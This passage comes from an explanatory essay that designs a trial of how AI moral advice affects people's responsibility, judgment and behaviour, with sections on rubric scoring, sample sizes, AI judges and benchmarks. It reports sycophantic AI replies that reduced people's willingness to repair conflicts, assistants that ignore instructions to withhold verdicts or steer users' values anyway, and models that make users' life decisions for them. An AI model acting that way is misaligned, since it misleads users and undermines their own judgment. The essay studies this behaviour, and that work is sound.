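A day after the conversation, participants would explain their decision to an imagined critic without looking at the chat. Software can measure how much of the explanation they copied from the transcript. Participants would then judge a variation on their own case, such as rounded-up mileage instead of padded taxi fares. This second task is close to Hills's test of understanding.

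What people do matters more than these ratings or their stated intentions, but it is harder to observe. Three weeks after the conversation, researchers could ask people what they had done and request a copy of any message they sent, with the names removed. If both sides agree, researchers could also ask the other person whether they received an apology and whether it seemed sincere. Many participants will refuse, and nobody should contact a colleague who doesn't know about the report, so this evidence will cover only some cases.

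#### Blame

Independent observers would read participants' accounts and rate, on separate scales, how much blame the participant, the adviser and the adviser's developer each deserve.

If people in the verdict group behave worse, observers will blame them more for what they did, whoever advised them. Researchers can separate the adviser's effect on blame from the effect of the behavior by randomly varying the adviser in each account and keeping the other facts the same. For example, one observer reads that an employee reported a colleague after asking an AI, another reads that the employee asked a friend, and a third reads that the employee asked nobody.

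#### Unaided judgment of new cases

Participants would judge a set of unfamiliar cases without help before the trial, at the end of the eight weeks, and four weeks after they stop using their assigned source. The second test can show whether people have become worse at judging cases without AI, and the third whether they recover, which helps to separate the kinds of decline. The no-AI group, which the colonoscopy studies lacked, shows how much people improve through practice or by getting used to the test.

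### Scoring reasons without an answer key

Most of these cases have no agreed verdict to mark against, but researchers can mark the reasoning instead. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of language models' moral reasoning, uses 23,018 criteria that 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote for 1,000 scenarios. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if it describes a fault. An invented rubric for the expense case might look like this:

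| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Asks how certain it is that the claims are false | 3 |
| Considers what dismissal would do to the colleague | 3 |
| Considers who pays for the false claims | 2 |
| Explains why some considerations outweigh others | 3 |
| Relies on facts that the case doesn't contain | −1 |

An explanation gains the weight of each criterion it handles well and loses the weight of each it handles badly. Dividing the result by the sum of the weights, ignoring minus signs, gives a score between −1 and 1. If the employee does everything right except consider who pays, the score is (3 + 3 − 2 + 3 + 1)/12, or about 0.67. An employee can get that score whether they recommend a report or a private word.

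*MoReBench* checks whether such rubrics favor one side. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote arguments of low, medium and high quality, and another wrote strong arguments for the opposite conclusions. Better arguments scored higher, but strong arguments on opposite sides scored almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.55. Thirty dilemmas are too few to rule out a small bias. The experts also decided which considerations count, and 83% of the experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

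*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) has useful instructions for writing rubrics. The criteria should reflect what most good answers would include rather than one line of argument, and they should not depend on any named moral theory. Researchers also need a word limit, because longer answers have more chances to meet each criterion. People who have spent eight weeks with a wordy assistant may have learned to write longer lists without thinking any better.

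A few cases should have clear answers, such as whether to claim expenses for a dinner that never happened. Researchers could also attach bad advice to some of the invented cases and see who rejects it. They should never do this with participants' real decisions.

### How many people the trial needs

The usual formula for comparing the averages of two groups of equal size is

n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

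The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real effect. The value 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d, the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The top of the fraction is 15.68. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed per group. Detecting an effect of 0.5 takes 15.68/0.25, or about 63 people per group, while detecting an effect of 0.24 takes 15.68/0.0576, or about 273.

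It is safer to assume the smaller effect. If responsibility ratings have the same standard deviation as in the die-roll experiment, 37 points, an effect of 0.24 standard deviations is about 9 points out of 100. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found main effects of only about 0.2 in a three-week trial of AI advice. Detecting an effect of 0.18 would take 484 people per group.

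Five groups of 273, or 1,365 people in all, are too few for five comparisons. If each comparison has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is well above 5%. The simplest correction allows each comparison a 1% risk, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.58 and the required group size to about 406. If 15% drop out, researchers must start with 478 per group, or 2,390 in all. This sample size allows for only one main outcome, so they must name it in advance or correct for the others too.

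For some outcomes, a study can use fewer participants if it records their views before they get advice and adjusts for those views in the analysis. In Maier and colleagues' two advice groups, people's initial preferences accounted for about two thirds of the variation in their final donations. Adjusting for equally predictive views would cut the required sample by about two thirds. This doesn't work for felt responsibility, because people can't say how responsible they feel for a decision they haven't made.

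### What could go wrong

**Guessing the purpose.** Participants who realize that the trial is about responsibility may try to look responsible. Researchers can describe the trial as a study of difficult decisions, avoid mentioning the other groups, and ask at the end what participants thought it was about. They should explain the full purpose afterwards, as Cheng and colleagues did.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sycophantic replies lowered people's willingness to repair a conflict more than twice as much when the conflict was imaginary as when it was their own. The studies also differed in other ways, but a trial with invented dilemmas could easily exaggerate the effects. Using real decisions makes the results noisier, however, because everyone brings a different one.

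**Inaccurate self-reports.** The donated chat records showed that people misremember how they use AI, and they may also misreport what they did with its advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice, as did 59.5% of a control group who had only discussed their hobbies. Some of the control group may have received tips about their hobbies, but the 75.6% figure clearly means little without that comparison.

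**Dropout.** Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of participants until the follow-up. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 15.7% of people in the AI groups missed at least one of 12 sessions, while 10% of the control group, who had only two surveys to complete, missed one. Unequal dropout can create a false result. If the flag annoys people who dislike responsibility and they leave, the remaining participants will look more responsible even if the flag changed nobody. Researchers should give every group the same amount to do and try to collect final answers even from people who stop early. They should also analyze everyone as part of the group they were assigned to, including people in the no-AI group who consult a chatbot at home.

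**Changing models.** A company may update its assistant during a study. Luettgau and colleagues used a fixed, dated version of GPT-4o, as did Ibrahim and colleagues. For the invented cases, researchers can also show everyone the same stored answers, as one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* did. They can't do this with live conversations. A fixed version may also be out of date by the time the results appear.

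**Assistants that ignore their instructions.** An assistant told to help people reason without giving a verdict may still give one in the tenth message. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audits an AI agent against its instructions, using conversations from a trial by Soh and colleagues that compared AI-guided career reflection with a written journal. People who had talked to the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. Without an audit, nobody could tell whether such an effect came from the intended questions or from something the agent added.

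### Scoring the assistant instead of the user

Researchers can't read every conversation in a trial this size, so they would probably use an AI judge. The judge is a language model that receives a question, an answer, a definition of each label and a few examples, and returns a label. Cheng and colleagues used one in their study of oracle use to decide whether an answer was oracular. Researchers could use the same tool to count how often the scaffolding assistant gives verdicts when it shouldn't.

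People then label a sample of the same answers to check the judge. Simple percentages can mislead. Suppose 90% of answers contain a verdict, and the judge and a person each apply the label "verdict" to 90% of them at random. They will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

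A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. If the two agree on 85% of these answers when chance alone would give 82%, kappa is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17. When Cheng and colleagues sorted users' messages into nine categories, agreement was just over 70% and chance agreement was about 11%, so kappa was 0.59/0.89, or about 0.66, which researchers usually consider substantial. For oracular answers, kappa was 0.72 between two people, and 0.64 and 0.66 between each of them and the judge. Maier and colleagues dropped any label for which kappa between their judge and a human coder was below 0.60.

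A high kappa shows that the judge can stand in for the people who checked it, but those people may share its mistakes.

#### What the benchmarks cover

AI judges also make it easier to test assistants without any users. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scored 25 models on six behaviors: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, deferring important decisions, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. A language model wrote 500 test messages for each behavior. The judge starts every answer at 10 points and deducts points for each fault. For example, when a student asks for guidance but not the solution, an answer loses seven points for giving the solution and four for asking no guiding questions.

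The tests for deferring decisions most closely resemble requests for moral advice. An imaginary user asks the model to make an important life decision, promises to act on the answer, and gives reasons why the model should decide. Anthropic's models scored 59.5% on average, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. Models typically expressed hesitation but still made a recommendation.

The judge's scores matched the average of several crowdworkers better than a typical crowdworker's did (0.58 against 0.32 on a measure similar to kappa). The crowdworkers' low figure shows how little people agree on what supporting someone's agency means. Models' scores can also change quickly from one generation to the next. On social boundaries, versions of Claude 3.5 scored about 90%, but Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

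#### Why a score can't show an effect on users

*HumanAgencyBench* tests responses to single messages from invented users, and *MoReBench* tests how models reason, so neither measures what happens to a person afterwards. Maier and colleagues' trial shows that a model's answer to a test question can also differ greatly from the advice it gives people. When the researchers asked the model the donation question directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation with real people, it suggested donating about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers.

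Even an accurate description of the advice may not predict its effect. ChatGPT affirmed people's plans in 87% of conversations and human advisers did so in 47%, yet donations did not differ. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, assistants instructed to recommend nothing still shifted people's values, so an assistant could pass a test for withholding verdicts and influence its users anyway.

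A benchmark also reflects its designers' values. An assistant gains points for deferring important decisions whether or not deferring helps anyone. Sturgeon and colleagues caution against treating the scores as an objective measure of agency and call for randomized trials. If trials found that a certain kind of answer weakened people's judgment, researchers could use a benchmark to check new models for it quickly.

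### Which results would favor which answer

Researchers should commit to an interpretation before they see the data, because almost any pattern can support a favorite policy afterwards.

The results would most favor verdicts if people who received them treated others better and made fewer mistakes in the clear cases, while judging new cases as well as the no-AI group and feeling just as responsible. If the human advisers' verdicts caused the same losses as the AI's, the problem would be taking verdicts from anyone, and banning AI verdicts might just lead people to ask a friend, with the same effect.

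The case for scaffolding would be strongest if people who received it gave better reasons and judged new cases better than the verdict group, without treating anyone worse in the meantime. They should also do better than people who reflected alone, since otherwise the assistant would be unnecessary. Researchers would also need to check what people decided. If the scaffolding group chose private conversations over reports far more often than the no-AI group, the assistant's questions might have steered them.

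The flag would be worth adding if people who saw it checked more facts before acting or followed through on more apologies. Higher ratings of responsibility alone would be weak evidence for adding it, and more guilt without a change in behavior would be evidence against it.

The case for withholding help would be strongest if the no-AI group did better than both the verdict and scaffolding groups. Even then, never having an assistant is different from asking one and getting a refusal, which might annoy people or signal that the question is serious. A follow-up trial could borrow from *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), an experiment on financial choices. Its AI adviser gave some participants no advice on two of eight tasks, and all the advice it did give was correct, so any effect of abstaining couldn't come from better advice.

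The results may well be mixed, because verdicts could prevent more harm now while scaffolding builds more skill for later. A trial can measure both effects but can't determine how much added skill would make up for an unfair dismissal. The best kind of answer may also differ between clear and contested questions. Detecting that difference takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size, because each half of the sample gives a noisier estimate and the comparison combines the noise of both. This trial would need more than 9,000 participants to detect it.
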